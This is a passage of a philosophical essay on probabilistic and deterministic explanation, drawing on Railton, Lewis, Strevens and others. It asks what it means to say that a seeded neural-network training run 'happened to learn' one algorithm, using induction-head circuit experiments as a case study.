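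In another of Railton's examples, 99% of people with infectious mononucleosis develop swollen lymph glands. The other 1% might have some initial condition that prevents swelling. The 99% figure would then be a frequency rather than a law, and whether each patient developed swelling would have been determined from the start. Railton calls processes "pseudo-random" when they look indeterministic only because of hidden workings or uncontrolled starting conditions. His description fits a seeded run, though he was not writing about computer programs.

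Railton's account excludes roulette, weather forecasts and actuarial tables. Critics might object, since these are the most familiar uses of probability, but Railton accepts the consequence: "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance."

A seeded run therefore calls for a deterministic explanation. In *Explanations are like salted peanuts*, Cohnitz sets out Railton's version alongside the probabilistic schema. One describes the mechanism, derives from that description a law that whatever is F becomes G, and then states that the case was F. The outcome follows as a conclusion, so there is no addendum. For the run with seed 42, the law is that a machine that correctly carries out R with this seed produces a network that uses A.

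Because hardware errors are possible, a strictly correct explanation of the run would still contain a probability, but one very slightly below 1 instead of 0.3. Railton similarly points out that opening the only circuit to a lamp does not quite guarantee that the lamp goes out, since enough atoms nearby could decay at the right moment to keep it glowing.

If a quantum device picked the seed, its selection of 42 would need a probabilistic explanation, and everything after that would need a deterministic one. Railton (1981) allows one explanation to contain both probabilistic and deterministic links, as long as no single link is treated as both.

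### The ideal explanatory text

People rarely give all five lines. They may say that a Geiger counter is clicking because the rock contains uranium, and this seems to explain the clicking although it states no law. Railton treats such a remark as information about an ideal explanatory text. For an outcome with causes, this text would describe every event and law in the causal network leading to the outcome, and all the mechanisms involved, at every level of description. Nobody could write it down, and it might be infinitely long. Scientists aim only to be able to supply any part of it on request.

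A remark explains an outcome to the extent that it helps someone work out what the ideal text contains, so explanations come in degrees. The remark about the rock identifies one central element of that text. Someone who explains a lobster's blue colour as a very rare random mutation provides more information. The listener learns that part of the text is probabilistic, which process was involved, and roughly how improbable the result was.

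The ideal text for the run with seed 42 is deterministic, apart from the tiny chance of a hardware error. A complete log of the run would supply one part of the text, described in terms of weights and updates. But the text covers every level of description, so it would also include an account of how the network came to use algorithm A, and nobody can simply read that account off the log.

There is no probabilistic text for the figure of 30% to describe. Railton thinks, however, that statistics can also provide information about a deterministic text, and his main example is classical statistical mechanics. The present state of a gas results from its exact earlier state and Newton's laws. The usual explanation of why a gas is close to equilibrium does not mention its exact earlier state. It appeals to results showing that a gas would, over infinite time, spend most of its time near equilibrium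 from almost any starting state. (Whether these results apply to real gases over finite times is disputed, as Railton acknowledges.)

These results show that the large-scale outcome of the causal process is robust to changes in the starting state. Railton compares this to learning that, according to some account of the First World War, a world war would have broken out even without the attack in Sarajevo. The full causal history includes the attack, but anyone who wants to understand the war would also want to know that it did not depend on that event.

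Statistics can also point to a relevant factor. A correlation between cotton fibres in the air and brown lung disease among mill workers can help explain their high rate of the disease, even if the disease develops deterministically, because the fibres belong in the ideal text. Similarly, if A is more common with strong weight decay than with weak, that difference suggests the ideal text for a run of R should mention weight decay.

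The 30% figure shows that learning A was not a robust outcome, since most other seeds would have led to B. This is a useful fact about the process, but it doesn't identify anything in the numbers produced from seed 42 that led to A. The total across many seeds is robust, because almost any 1,000 different seeds will give about 300 networks that learn A.

### Patterns in many outcomes

The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that ideal texts cannot explain robust patterns of this kind. Cohnitz describes Batterman's example, the chaos game. A player marks the three corners of a triangle, puts a pencil on one of them and rolls a three-sided die to select a corner. The player draws a dot halfway between the pencil and the selected corner, then rolls again and repeats the step from the new dot. After many rolls, the dots in nearly every game form a Sierpinski triangle, a figure made of triangles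 nested inside triangles.

If dice are deterministic, the ideal text for one game explains each roll and hence each dot. Batterman objects that this explains one picture, but not why nearly all games produce the same figure. He prefers to explain that with the law of large numbers, which implies that a game has probability one of producing the figure, although a few orderly sequences of rolls would not. He also attributes this robustness to how the starting conditions are distributed, and denies Railton's claim that it is a feature of the causal process.

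Cohnitz replies that the ideal text for one game was never meant to explain a regularity, which is a separate thing to explain. If the regularity is only a frequency among actual games, the texts for all those games together explain it. If it is a law, it has its own derivation from more basic laws. He regards results like the law of large numbers as useful shorthand for facts that would take long to spell out.

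The runs of R support Cohnitz on the first point. Complete logs of all 1,000 runs entail that 300 learned A, and no single log has to account for this total. But Batterman seems right that something is missing from the logs, since we can't tell from them how many of the next 1,000 runs will learn A.

A computer that plays the chaos game for long enough will draw almost exactly the same figure with seed 42 as with seed 43, so an explanation of the figure does not need to mention the seed. But an explanation of why one run of R learned A and another learned B must mention the seed or something that the seed determines.

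### True premises and the wrong cause

An argument can satisfy a formal model of explanation and still cite the wrong cause. In a standard example, everyone who eats a pound of arsenic dies within a day, and a man eats a pound of arsenic. These premises entail that he will die within a day, but they don't explain his death, because a bus kills him before the poison can work.

This example does not work against Railton's five lines as it stands. Suppose arsenic alone gives a 0.9 probability of death within a day. People who have eaten arsenic and are about to be hit by a bus have a higher probability of death, so a law that gives everyone who eats arsenic a probability of 0.9 is false. One could restrict the law to people whom nothing else harms, as the uranium law excludes outside radiation, but then it would not apply to this man.

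A counterexample therefore needs an intervening cause that leaves the probability unchanged. Suppose a quantum device supplies all the random numbers for R, so that every run has a real 0.3 chance of learning A. Halfway through one run, a technician replaces its weights with those from another run of R at the same stage, without testing either network. The swap leaves the probability of ending with A at 0.3. If this run ends with A, the law, the conditions, the deduced probability and the addendum are all true. But the numbers the device supplied in the first half of the run did not affect the result.

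Railton could reply that the mechanism in line 1 must be the one that actually produced the outcome. Cohnitz thinks requiring a mechanism filters out explanations that only look adequate. But the reply depends on knowing what actually produced the outcome, which the five lines do not define. Railton partly concedes the point. He does not think that bringing an event under a causal law is enough to explain it, and he admits that he has shown mainly by example how his model goes further.

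The ideal explanatory text avoids the problem because it describes every link in the causal network, including the swap. But this assumes that there are facts about which events caused which, and Railton's model uses such facts without providing a test for them.

### Deterministic chances in the schema

Someone who believes in deterministic chance might try to put a deterministic chance in line 2. Glynn considers how to explain the traits of a pea plant, Tom. Mendel's laws give Tom a 0.5 chance of inheriting two matching versions of the gene for shape, and the same for colour, so the chance that both pairs match is 0.25. If both pairs do match, Glynn thinks a good explanation would cite the cross and this 0.25 chance. He adds that an explanation that cites the exact microphysical circumstances, which give a chance of 1, might be "still more satisfying".

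The genetic explanation fits Railton's schema well. Line 1 describes how each parent's two versions of a gene separate when the parent forms sex cells, and line 2 gives every such cross a chance of 0.25 at the level of genetics. According to Glynn, differences between crosses at the level of particles do not make that law false.

Railton would reject the explanation if the underlying physics were deterministic. He holds that a probability can explain an outcome only if it helps bring that outcome about. He also refuses to treat one link as both probabilistic and deterministic, as level-relative chances require. He says, however, that his model could use "objective, physical, lawful, single-case probabilities by any other name". Glynn's chances are objective, lawful and about single cases, but it is doubtful whether they are physical in Railton's sense.

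Glynn's remark about the more satisfying explanation also supports much of Railton's view. If the microphysical explanation is better, the 0.25 looks like something to cite when that explanation is unavailable. Cohnitz defends a general form of this ranking, arguing that an explanation citing a more fundamental mechanism has greater explanatory value because it supplies more of the ideal text. He therefore compares explanations to salted peanuts, because each one leaves people wanting another. Geneticists have a good reason to stop at 0.25 because nobody can trace every particle in a pea cross, but researchers who can rerun seed 42 and record every step have less reason to stop at 0.3.

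Emery works in the other direction, identifying chances as the probabilities that explain frequencies. In her doctoral thesis, *Chance, Indeterminacy, and Explanation* (Emery 2012), Sally, the physicist with the silver atoms, notices that a neighbour's cat is usually under the porch when it rains. She concludes that on a rainy day the cat is very probably there. This probability is a sound guide to belief, but it does not explain why the cat is usually there. Presumably the cat goes there because it dislikes getting wet. With the silver atoms, no hidden feature separates those that go up from those that go down. So either the high probability of going up explains why most of them do, or nothing does.

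Emery applies her criterion only to patterns of events. She thinks a robust pattern calls for explanation in a way that the deflection of a single atom does not. Albert and Loewer accept a stronger criterion that also covers single events. When the fundamental laws are deterministic, Emery takes chances to be objective measures over a relevant class of alternative possibilities.

For R, the alternatives would be the seeds, and the measure would be the share of them that lead to A. This share explains why about 30% of the seeds in a large, varied sample lead to A, so 0.3 could count as a chance in an extended version of Emery's sense. Even then, 0.3 would not necessarily explain the result of seed 42.

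*A Reply to Nina Emery* (2022) recommends scepticism about a proposed explanation when the only evidence for it is the fact it is supposed to explain. If researchers infer a probability of 0.3 from the 1,000 runs and then cite it to explain those runs, they have given no independent reason to believe in it. Further runs with new seeds would confirm that the frequency is stable, but to show that 0.3 is more than a summary of results, researchers would have to derive it from the recipe, as physicists derive λ from the structure of the nucleus.

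### The schema filled in for recipe R

With the 30% figure in place of λ, most of Railton's lines are missing or fail.

| Line | Uranium nucleus u | Run of R with seed 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Escape through the barrier, from which physicists derive λ | Missing: nobody has derived 30% from the network, data and updates |
| Law | Every undisturbed nucleus has the same probability of decay | Missing: 300 of 1,000 runs learned A, which is a frequency |
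| Conditions | u was an undisturbed uranium-238 nucleus | Present: this was a run of R |
| Deduced probability | Follows from the law and the conditions | Does not follow from a frequency |
| Addendum | u decayed | Present: the run learned A |

The remaining claim is that 30% of runs of R learned A and this run was one of them. It has the same form as "99% of patients develop swollen glands, and so did this one".

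Researchers sometimes know part of the mechanism. For example, Zhong and colleagues suggest that attention supplies the multiplication that the Clock algorithm needs. If they are right, this is explanatory information by Railton's standards, but nobody could use it to calculate how often a particular training recipe leads to Clock.

The imaginary case of a single decisive weight shows what a complete account would add. Suppose someone proves that R leads to A exactly when the first initial weight is in the top 30% of the bell curve, which means more than 0.52 standard deviations above the average. If a quantum device draws the weight, every line of the schema can be filled in for the moment just before the draw:

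1. R's updates lead to A when the first weight is above the threshold and to B otherwise, and the device's draws follow a bell curve.
2. Every run of R that uses the device therefore has probability 0.3 of learning A.
3. This was such a run.
4. It therefore had probability 0.3 of learning A.
5. It did learn A.

If the weight comes from seed 42 instead, line 2 is false again, because the seed determines which side of the threshold the weight is on. But if the generator turns seed 42 into a first weight 0.9 standard deviations above the average, that fact and the proof about the threshold still entail that the run learns A. They also answer the contrastive question, since the run would have learned B if that weight had been below the threshold.

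Without such an account, the deterministic explanation has the same gap as the probabilistic one. "R with seed 42 always leads to A" is true and allows perfect prediction, but like the rule about the barometer, it does not explain how the result comes about.

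## What "this run happened to learn algorithm A" explains

Researchers who remark that a run happened to learn A are rarely offering a law, a mechanism or a percentage. They could mean any of four things:

1. The recipe gave A some chance, and A occurred.
2. Nothing in the recipe favoured A over B.
3. Some feature of this run's start, which the speaker does not name, led to A.
4. The speaker picked this run out because it had learned A.

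We can call these the chance reading, the no-favour reading, the hidden-cause reading and the selection reading. They are mostly compatible, and a speaker may not have decided between them.

The remark might explain that the run learned A, that it learned A rather than B, or that about 30% of the runs of R learn A. Why the trained network gives its answers is a further question for mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count an explanation of a network as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own activations at each layer. An explanation of the network's answers based on "this network uses A" can be faithful in this sense, and how the network came to use A doesn't affect how faithful the explanation is.

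### What each reading explains

Lewis (1986) argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history, the branching set of events on which it depended. This is a generous standard for testing the four readings. The information may be only that the history contains an event of a certain kind, which the speaker cannot identify. It may also be negative. If someone asks why a CIA man was present when His Excellency dropped dead, the answer "just coincidence" tells them that no plot was among the causes.

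| Reading | Why this run learned A | Why A rather than B | Why about 30% of runs learn A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | A partial explanation, if there is such a chance | No explanation | No explanation, since the 30% is the evidence for the chance |
| No-favour | Negative information about the causes | Only that the answer lies outside the recipe | False of R, which leads to B more often |
| Hidden-cause | Some cause lies in the start | The same cause, still without a name | No explanation |
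| Selection | No explanation | No explanation | No explanation, but a reason to distrust reported frequencies |

The chance reading combines a probability with an outcome, and a single run supplies only the outcome. One success in one run is compatible with almost any share of seeds leading to A. A few more runs can show that both results are possible. With R, there is a 91% probability that at least one of two further seeds leads to B. Hundreds of seeds all leading to A would refute the reading, because the recipe would have made A almost certain and "happened" would add nothing. Estimating the chance takes many runs, and even a precise figure needs a defence of the kind that Glynn or Loewer offers before it counts as this run's chance of learning A.

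The no-favour reading can be taken as either of two claims. The first is that A and B are equally common among runs of R. This is false, and 100 runs would probably be enough to show it, since a count as low as 30 would come up less than once in 10,000 such experiments if the true share were half. The second is that no setting in the recipe made A more common than it would otherwise have been. In the weight decay example, the first claim is true and the second is false. Half the runs learned A with strong decay, but only 10% did with weak decay, so strong decay had raised the frequency of A fivefold. To refute the second claim, a researcher has to change settings and retrain, because runs of a single recipe don't show how common A would be under different settings.

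The hidden-cause reading is very hard to refute because it amounts to the claim that something about the start led to A, which must be true of any deterministic run that learned A. Only a repetition with the same seed that ended in B would count against it. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, agrees with Strevens that "the toss had initial conditions that led to a six" does not explain why a die landed on six. The result follows from that premise by logic alone, and no causal step corresponds to the inference. "Seed 42 gave the run a start that leads to A" fails to explain A for the same reason.

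Still, the remark has a little content. Lewis discusses the doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a traditional example of an empty explanation. Lewis points out that this explanation excludes some hypotheses, such as one in which opium is inert and the merchants secretly give every patient a real sleeping drug. Similarly, the hidden-cause reading excludes the case in which a technician swapped the weights halfway through the run.

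The reading is more interesting if it means that the feature lies in one identifiable part of the start. Researchers could test this by taking 20 sets of initial weights and 20 data orders and training all 400 combinations. If the initial weights determine which algorithm a run learns, all 20 runs that share a set of weights will learn the same one, and if the data order determines it, the same will be true of runs that share an order. If 30% of the runs learn A whichever weights or order they share, then neither part determines the result by itself, and the speaker will have a hard time naming the feature. In that case, the chance that all 20 runs with a given set of weights learn the same algorithm would be less than 1 in 1,000.

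The selection reading explains why a particular run is reported. If a researcher trains ten networks from R and looks for one that learned A, she has a 97% chance of finding at least one. This explains very well why her talk features an A network. It does not explain why that network learned A, because she picked it after training had finished, so her choice had no effect on the training. Zhao and colleagues mention seed 93 because it gave the sharpest jump among 250 seeds. One of the seeds had to give the sharpest jump, so seed 93's curve may need no more explanation than any other seed's. A dated record showing that the researchers chose the seed and committed to reporting it before the run began would refute the selection reading.

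### Why A rather than B

That the run learned A rather than B is the hardest of the three facts to explain by chance. Lewis shows why with an example from his own travels. In 1979 he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University had invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause of the trip, but it would equally have been a cause of a trip to any of the other cities, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than to one of them. Someone who asks why one thing happened rather than another wants to know how the actual causal history differs from the one the alternative would have had.

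If the process is a matter of chance, there is no such difference. A uranium nucleus that decays in a certain minute has the same history it would have had if it had survived the minute. Lewis concludes that nobody can explain why a chance process gave one result rather than the other, whatever their probabilities. But the decay still has a causal history, and information about that history answers the plain question of why the nucleus decayed. People readily explain chance events, yet feel that a chance process gives one result rather than another for no reason. Lewis thinks that distinguishing the two questions removes this apparent conflict.

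Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, rejects positions of this kind as an untenable compromise. If we can explain an outcome that the past did not determine, he argues, we can also explain why it occurred rather than some other outcome. His test for whether a factor X bears on the question compares two probabilities, both on the supposition that one of the two outcomes occurred. With K for background facts, X is relevant to "why A rather than B?" when

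P(A | X & K & (A or B)) ≠ P(A | K & (A or B)).

The supposition matters when there are more than two possible outcomes. Imagine a shortened version of R in which half the runs learn neither algorithm, 15% learn A and 35% learn B. With longer training, every run learns A or B, and the shares become 30% and 70%. Longer training has doubled the frequency of A, but among runs that learn one of the two algorithms, A's share is 30% in both versions. By Hitchcock's test, the length of training is therefore relevant to why a run learned A rather than neither algorithm, but not to why it learned A rather than B, which seems right.

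Some factors also pass the test but seem to explain nothing. Weak decay passes because it lowers the probability of A from 0.3 to 0.1, yet it would be odd to say that a run learned A rather than B because it had weak decay. Sober (2020), in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, objects that a cause can be relevant to a contrast without explaining it. On his account, the cause must also make the actual outcome more probable than the alternative. A fair coin cannot explain why a toss landed heads rather than tails, even if choosing it over a coin biased towards tails raised the probability of heads. Strong decay is like the fair coin because it raises the frequency of A from 10% to 50% but does not make A more probable than B.

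Sober applies his condition to 1,000 draws from an urn in which 20% of the balls are green and the rest red. If 205 of the draws are green, the contents of the urn explain why each of the 795 red draws was red rather than green, but not why any of the green draws was green rather than red. If the figures for R are genuine probabilities, the recipe likewise explains why each of its 700 B runs learned B rather than A, but not why any of its 300 A runs learned A rather than B.

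What R can explain depends on the alternative, though. Sober points out that the urn does explain why a ball was green rather than purple, since it contains no purple balls. If no seed of R leads to a third algorithm, C, then R can explain why a run learned A rather than C. A researcher who says a run happened to learn A may have expected C, in which case the recipe could be all the explanation she needs.

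The question of why a seeded run learned A rather than B also has an answer, even by Lewis's strict standard. The run that started on Tuesday could have learned B only if its seed, its recipe or the working of its hardware had been different. Investigators can therefore look for the difference between the actual history and the history that B would have had. A true deterministic account also meets Sober's requirement, because it gives the actual result a probability of 1 and every alternative a probability of 0. Sober argues that such an account therefore explains every contrast between the actual outcome and the alternatives, while a probabilistic account often explains only some.

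### "Because the seed was 42"

The shortest deterministic answer to why the run learned A is that its seed was 42. The seed and the training recipe together entail that the run learns A, and with seed 43 it would have learned B. Philosophers often look for both entailment and counterfactual support in an explanation, yet this answer would satisfy hardly anyone who asked the question. Sober requires an explanation to describe the causes adequately, and says that not every true description does so. He leaves open what makes a description adequate, but the seed answer suggests one way a true description can be inadequate.

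Suppose a programmer adds a line at the start of the training script that draws one random number and prints it. The program makes no other use of the number. But if the generator updates an internal state with each call, the extra call shifts every later number by one place. The first initial weight now gets the number that used to go to the second, and so on through the network. With seed 42, the script now produces a different set of initial weights, which may well lead to B.

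Discarding one random number can change which algorithm the run learns, as the 16-seed generator described earlier shows. The generator turns a state x into the remainder of 5x + 3 after division by 16, and the run learns A if the number it uses is below 5. Starting from seed 3, the generator produces 2, 13, 4, 7 and so on. The run uses the 2 and learns A. If the program first draws a number and discards it, the run uses the 13 and learns B. This is the same run that seed 2 gave before, because the discarded call leaves the generator in state 2.

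| Program | Seeds that lead to A |
|---|---|
| Original | 0, 3, 6, 9, 13 |
| With one extra call first | 0, 2, 7, 9, 14 |

The number of seeds that lead to A is five out of 16 with or without the extra call. The call changes which seed produces which initial weights, but not how training turns those weights into a network. An explanation that cites the seed therefore has to change when somebody adds the call, while one that cites the initial weights does not. OPEN-1B's program avoids this shift by computing each weight from the seed and the weight's index, but renumbering the weights would have a similar effect.

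The seed is therefore a label for the initial weights and the data order. Typing 42 does cause the run to have those weights, so it belongs in the run's causal history. Lewis thinks that explanatory information can be true and still serve its recipient badly. One defect he lists is a form that makes the information hard to take in, or that keeps the recipient from picking out the part she wants. "R with seed 42" is an extreme case. It determines every weight at every step of training, but a person who hears it learns almost nothing about which of those weights mattered.

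### Three circuits and two starting strengths

A better answer would identify a property of the initial weights that determines which algorithm the model learns, whichever seed produced that property. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to this for a very small transformer.

The network sees four pairs of symbols followed by a single symbol, such as "ab, cd, ef, gh, c", and has to complete the last pair by finding the earlier c and copying the symbol that followed it. Transformers usually solve this with an induction head, a circuit made of two attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer adds information about each symbol to the one after it, so the d stores the fact that it followed a c. The head in the later layer uses this information to find the symbol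 that followed the earlier c, and copies that symbol, d, as the answer.

Musat and colleagues used a network with three layers and one attention head per layer, so the circuit can form in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. All three versions solve the task, so the data do not determine which one a run learns. A run can also end with a mixture.

Each circuit needs three components: one that looks back at the previous symbol, a link that lets the later layer match against what the earlier layer recorded, and one that reads out the answer. Some circuits share components, so there are seven in all. For each seed, the researchers drew starting strengths for the link from layer 1 to layer 2 (the 1–2 link) and the link from layer 2 to layer 3 (the 2–3 link), independently and uniformly between 0 and 0.6. The other five components started at zero.

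They then trained the network for up to 12,000 steps. After every step, they removed any change to the weights outside the seven components. They then rebuilt the trained network three times, each time keeping only one circuit's components, and counted the circuit that made the smallest errors on a fixed set of examples as the winner. They repeated this for several thousand seeds and plotted each seed as a point, with its two starting strengths as coordinates and a colour for the winning circuit.

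The colours form regions, and Musat and colleagues describe the boundaries between the 2–3 circuit's region and those of its two rivals as very sharp, whereas the 1–2 and 1–3 regions shade into each other. They judge this from the plot and do not report how often predictions of the winner from the starting strengths would be wrong.

Only the 2–3 circuit fits the simple rule that a circuit wins when its own components start strong. It tends to win when the 2–3 link starts strong. The 1–3 circuit seems to benefit from a strong 1–2 link, which it does not use, and it can win even when all three of its own components start at zero. The 1–2 circuit seems to need both a strong 1–2 link and a strong 2–3 link, although it uses only the 1–2 link.

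Their tentative explanation is that the 1–2 and 1–3 circuits can grow together because both need layer 1 to look back at the previous symbol. The 2–3 circuit conflicts with both because it would use the same layers differently. A strong 2–3 link may therefore help the 1–2 circuit indirectly, by strengthening the 2–3 circuit, which then holds back the 1–3 circuit. This would also explain the blurred boundary, since circuits that grow together can leave a network that uses both.

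One can now say that a run well inside the region of the 2–3 circuit learned that circuit because its 2–3 link started strong and its 1–2 link started weak, and that it would have learned another if the two strengths had been different enough. This explanation answers the contrastive question and uses neither the seed nor a probability for the winning circuit. It also makes the hidden-cause reading testable, because someone can set the two strengths by hand and train again. Near the blurred boundary, the two strengths predict the winner less reliably, and a statement of how often each circuit wins there may be the best available until somebody finds a further variable.

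The frequency across runs still needs an explanation, and this depends on how the starts are distributed. Write x and y for the two starting strengths, f(x, y) for their probability density, and Ω for the region in which a given circuit wins. The share of runs that learn the circuit is

∫∫ f(x, y) dx dy, taken over Ω.

In the experiment f is constant, so each circuit's share is the fraction of the square that its region covers. Changing the distribution of starting strengths can change that share without changing the mechanism that turns a start into a circuit. Suppose, to simplify the real boundaries, that a circuit won whenever the 2–3 link started above 0.42, whatever the strength of the other link. With starting strengths between 0 and 0.6, it would win in 30% of runs. If the researchers drew the strengths from 0 to 0.84 instead, it would win in 50%, and if they drew them from 0 to 0.4,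 it would never win.

The red and black bands on Strevens's wheel are so narrow that almost any smooth distribution of speeds gives red half the time. The regions in this network, by contrast, are few and large, so the frequencies depend largely on the chosen distribution of starting strengths. Frequencies counted over many seeds would still look stable, as they would with a single decisive weight, but they would change if the range of starting strengths changed.

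The experiment differs greatly from ordinary training, in which every weight starts at random and nothing restricts the network to seven components. Musat and colleagues claim only a partial answer for a simplified setting. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the data and the architecture, if a network starts in the small space that such components span, the average update keeps it there. They don't prove that a network starting elsewhere will move into that space, though in their experiments the weights of ordinary networks became aligned with it. For a two-layer network, training with only four components closely resembled unrestricted training. That comparison was about the competition between looking up the answer and memorising it, so it gives only indirect support to the three-layer result.

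The two-layer network is also an example of how a recipe can favour one solution in every run. Some symbols in the training data have a usual partner, which the network can memorise. Memorising is easier and comes first, and wherever it already gives the right answer there is almost no error left from which the lookup circuit could learn. Let r be the share of examples that ask about a rare symbol with no usual partner, and v the share of the remaining examples in which the usual partner is wrong. Musat and colleagues prove that, to a good approximation, memorising multiplies the average gradient for the lookup circuit by

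r + (1 − r)v.

If r and v are both 10%, the factor is 0.19, so the lookup circuit receives about a fifth of the gradient it would otherwise get and appears later. The calculation doesn't involve the seed. Given this result, a researcher who said that such a network just happened to memorise first, meaning that nothing in the recipe favoured memorising, would be wrong.

### When leaving out detail improves an explanation

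Citing two starting strengths explains the outcome more clearly than giving a full log of the run, although the log contains them. An argument in Strevens's book *Depth* (2008) could support the further claim that citing only the recipe and its 30% figure is clearer still. Strevens argues that a probabilistic explanation can be better than a fuller deterministic one, even when the process is deterministic and the full details are available. Gijsbers presents this argument and rejects it.

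The argument starts from a rule for removing irrelevant causes. Suppose a ball breaks a window. The gravity of Mars pulled very slightly on the ball, but the window would have broken wherever Mars had been, so the explanation omits Mars. It also omits the ball's colour, and it replaces the ball's exact mass and speed with the statement that its momentum exceeded a certain threshold. The rule is to keep removing information and making the rest more abstract as long as the remaining premises still entail, by causal steps, that the window broke.

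Now suppose that somebody spins a wheel of fortune 500 times, half its sections are red, and between 200 and 300 of the spins end on red. Gijsbers describes three explanations that Strevens compares:

- The first gives the speed of each spin, precisely enough to entail its colour.
- The second says that the actual speeds were smoothly spread and describes the features of the wheel that make half the speeds in any small range lead to red. Together these are supposed to entail the result.
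- The third says only that the speeds would very probably be smoothly spread, and so makes the result very probable.

Strevens ranks the list of 500 speeds far below the other two explanations, because most of the list made no difference to whether the count fell between 200 and 300. He ranks the probabilistic explanation slightly above the one based on the actual spread of speeds. The probabilistic explanation does not make the outcome certain, but it applies much more widely. Very little certainty is lost here, since a fair wheel would give a count outside that range less than once in 100,000 such series.

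Gijsbers denies that the actual spread of speeds can explain the count. However evenly 500 speeds are spread, they could all fall in red bands, so their spread doesn't entail anything about the count. If "smoothly spread" were defined to take account of where the red bands are, the premise would contain the result instead of describing its causes. Similarly, the fact that the researchers used seeds 1 to 1,000 doesn't entail that about 300 runs learned A, unless one adds which of those seeds lead to A. So there is no deterministic summary between the results of the individual runs and a statement of probability.

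Gijsbers also argues that a good explanation of a fact should explain whatever follows from that fact, as long as the alternatives in question stay comparable. Someone who understands why exactly 503 of 1,000 spins came up red surely understands why about half of them did. On Strevens's view, the list of speeds explains the exact number well but the approximate number badly. He replied to Gijsbers that the list contains details that matter only to the exact number, and that citing them as if they mattered to the approximate one could spoil the explanation. Gijsbers accepts the logic but thinks a good list would make clear which details matter to which number.

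After a drought on one of the Galápagos islands in 1976, the finches there had larger beaks on average, because large beaks can crack the tough nuts that were left. Strevens thinks that including what happened to individual birds would only make this explanation worse. Gijsbers also objects to this, replying that biologists leave out such details because they want to understand natural selection in general. If the average would have fallen had four particular large-beaked birds not escaped from predators, then those escapes help to explain what happened on that island in that year.

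This objection suggests where the argument for omitting detail succeeds with R. That about 30% of runs of R learn A is a general fact, which covers seeds nobody has tried. An account of how R's starts are distributed and which of them lead to A would explain this fact, which even complete logs of 1,000 runs do not. Gijsbers has no reason to disagree, since he accepts that scientists rightly prefer general explanations for general patterns. The dispute is about the approximate count in one particular set of 1,000 runs. Strevens has the better case if the question is why the count was near 300 rather than, say, 500, because exchanging any few of the seeds for others would hardly have changed it. Explaining the exact count of 300 requires the results of the individual runs. Sober takes the milder view that both kinds of explanation have virtues in such cases, since a long list of separate deterministic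 stories gives detail and a probabilistic explanation unifies them.

For the single run with seed 42, the argument does not justify an explanation that cites only the recipe. Strevens accepts a small loss of probability in return for a large gain in generality, but citing only the recipe instead of this run's starting state lowers the probability of A from 1 to 0.3. His rule for removing irrelevant causes should eliminate most of the run's log and leave a brief, abstract statement that still entails A. Depending on the facts about R, that statement might be something like "the first initial weight was above the threshold" or "the 2–3 link started strong".

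Strevens and Gijsbers disagree more sharply about single events that were probable anyway. A driver is about to leave a party when he remembers to thank his host and goes back inside. This delays him by five minutes, and on his way home he collides with a unicyclist. If he was drunk, the weather was terrible and the town was full of unicyclists, Strevens would leave the thanks out of the explanation, even though there would have been no accident without the delay. Gijsbers would include the thanks, because a listener who knew that the driver had been about to leave at a safe moment would want to hear about them.

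The corresponding case in training is a run that learned A under a recipe that leads to A in 95% of runs, but would have learned B if a single batch had been different. Strevens would leave the batch out of the explanation, while Gijsbers would cite it. They should agree about R, though. Strevens thinks that small matters of timing explain an accident when nothing had made it probable, because it was then "just a matter of unfortunate timing". Nothing in R made A probable, so even by his standard the particulars of seed 42's start belong in the explanation of why its run learned A.
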